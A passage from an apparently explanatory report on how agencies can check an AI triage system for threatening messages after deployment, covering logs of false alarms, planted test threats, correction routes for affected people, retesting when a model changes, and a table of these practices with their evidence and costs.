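No public study appears to have tested how well agencies can monitor a triage system after deployment. The case for most of these checks is based on reasoning and on failures in other systems.

When a linguist dismisses a flag as a false alarm, the agency can log the language, dialect, script and reason for the error, such as a mistranslation or a quoted threat. The log shows the precision of flags in each language and which phrases repeatedly cause false alarms, like the Palestinian expression about setting a wedding alight. It should also record whether the reviewer read the original text. At one minute per flag, logging 9,600 flags would take 160 hours, a tenth of a linguist's working year.

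A log of flags does not record the threats a system missed, so Sabadin and colleagues warn against treating a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened. Random checks of unflagged messages can reveal gross failures, such as blank translations or a dialect that the software always mislabels, but they are a poor way to measure the miss rate. In the million-message example, the weaker system left 40 threats among about 950,000 unflagged messages. A linguist who read 3,000 of these at random, at six messages an hour, would spend 500 hours for about a one in eight chance of finding even one threat.

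Planting test messages would be more efficient. Native speakers could write 200 realistic threats, and the agency could feed them through the live system with a hidden label so that nobody acts on them. This would measure the miss rate to within about 7 percentage points, at least for threats like those the speakers wrote.

A correction route lets an affected person or their lawyer challenge a translation and have someone reread the original. It is meant for false alarms that reviewers have missed. Yassin Aref's case shows that this can work, since a lawyer's challenge exposed the mistranslation. People can't challenge a flag they don't know about, and agencies have good reasons not to warn suspects during an investigation. Agencies could still tell people about the flag after taking action against them, and send any correction to every office that received the original flag.

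Experimental evidence supports retesting a model after it changes. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on additional English examples of one search task, its accuracy in Tamil fell from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its accuracy in English changed by no more than 3 points. An agency that retested only in English would have missed the drop. An agency also may not know that a model has changed. Microsoft's and Perplexity's services report a dated version, but the name gpt-6-luna doesn't include one. Rerunning a stored set of test messages every week would reveal most such changes at little cost. The agency would need to keep the messages out of training data and replace some of them regularly, because slang changes.

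A change in the messages can affect reliability as much as a change in the model. Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on one batch of tweets, aiming for 90% reliability, but when they applied them to another batch from the same collection, reliability in Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%. The agency should therefore set thresholds using recent messages of the kind it handles.

### Which practices have experimental support

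In the table, "experiment" means that researchers measured the problem or the remedy on a related task, since none of them used real threats.

| Practice | Error it targets | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test messages written or translated by people | Both | Experiment: machine-translated tests hid part of the gap | Writers in every language |
| Contrast pairs, dialects and informal scripts | Both | Experiment: they exposed errors that averages hid | Local knowledge |
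| At least 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages per language | Both | Simulation | Up to about $3,600 per language at the assumed pace |
| Speakers check a sample of a model's grading | Both | Experiment: judges were inconsistent across languages | Some of the speakers' time |
| Choosing the model by its results in the target language | Both | Experiment: large differences in Tamil | Testing several models |
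| Separate thresholds by language | False alarms or misses, depending on the setting | Experiment, but no help if AUC is near 0.5 | 100 to 500 labelled messages per language, and more human review |
| Abstaining when confidence is low | Both | Experiment, with mixed results | Linguists' time |
| Sending unsupported languages straight to a linguist | Both | Experiment: near-chance accuracy in an unseen language | Linguists' time |
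| Retesting when the model or the messages change | Both | Experiment: hidden losses in Tamil and Moroccan Arabic | A secret, regularly updated test set |
| Logging cleared flags by language | False alarms | Reasoning | About a minute per flag |
| Random checks of unflagged messages | Misses | Reasoning | Hundreds of hours for few finds |
| Planting test threats in the live system | Misses | Reasoning | Writers, and safeguards against mix-ups |
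| Correction routes for affected people | False alarms | Reasoning and individual cases | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
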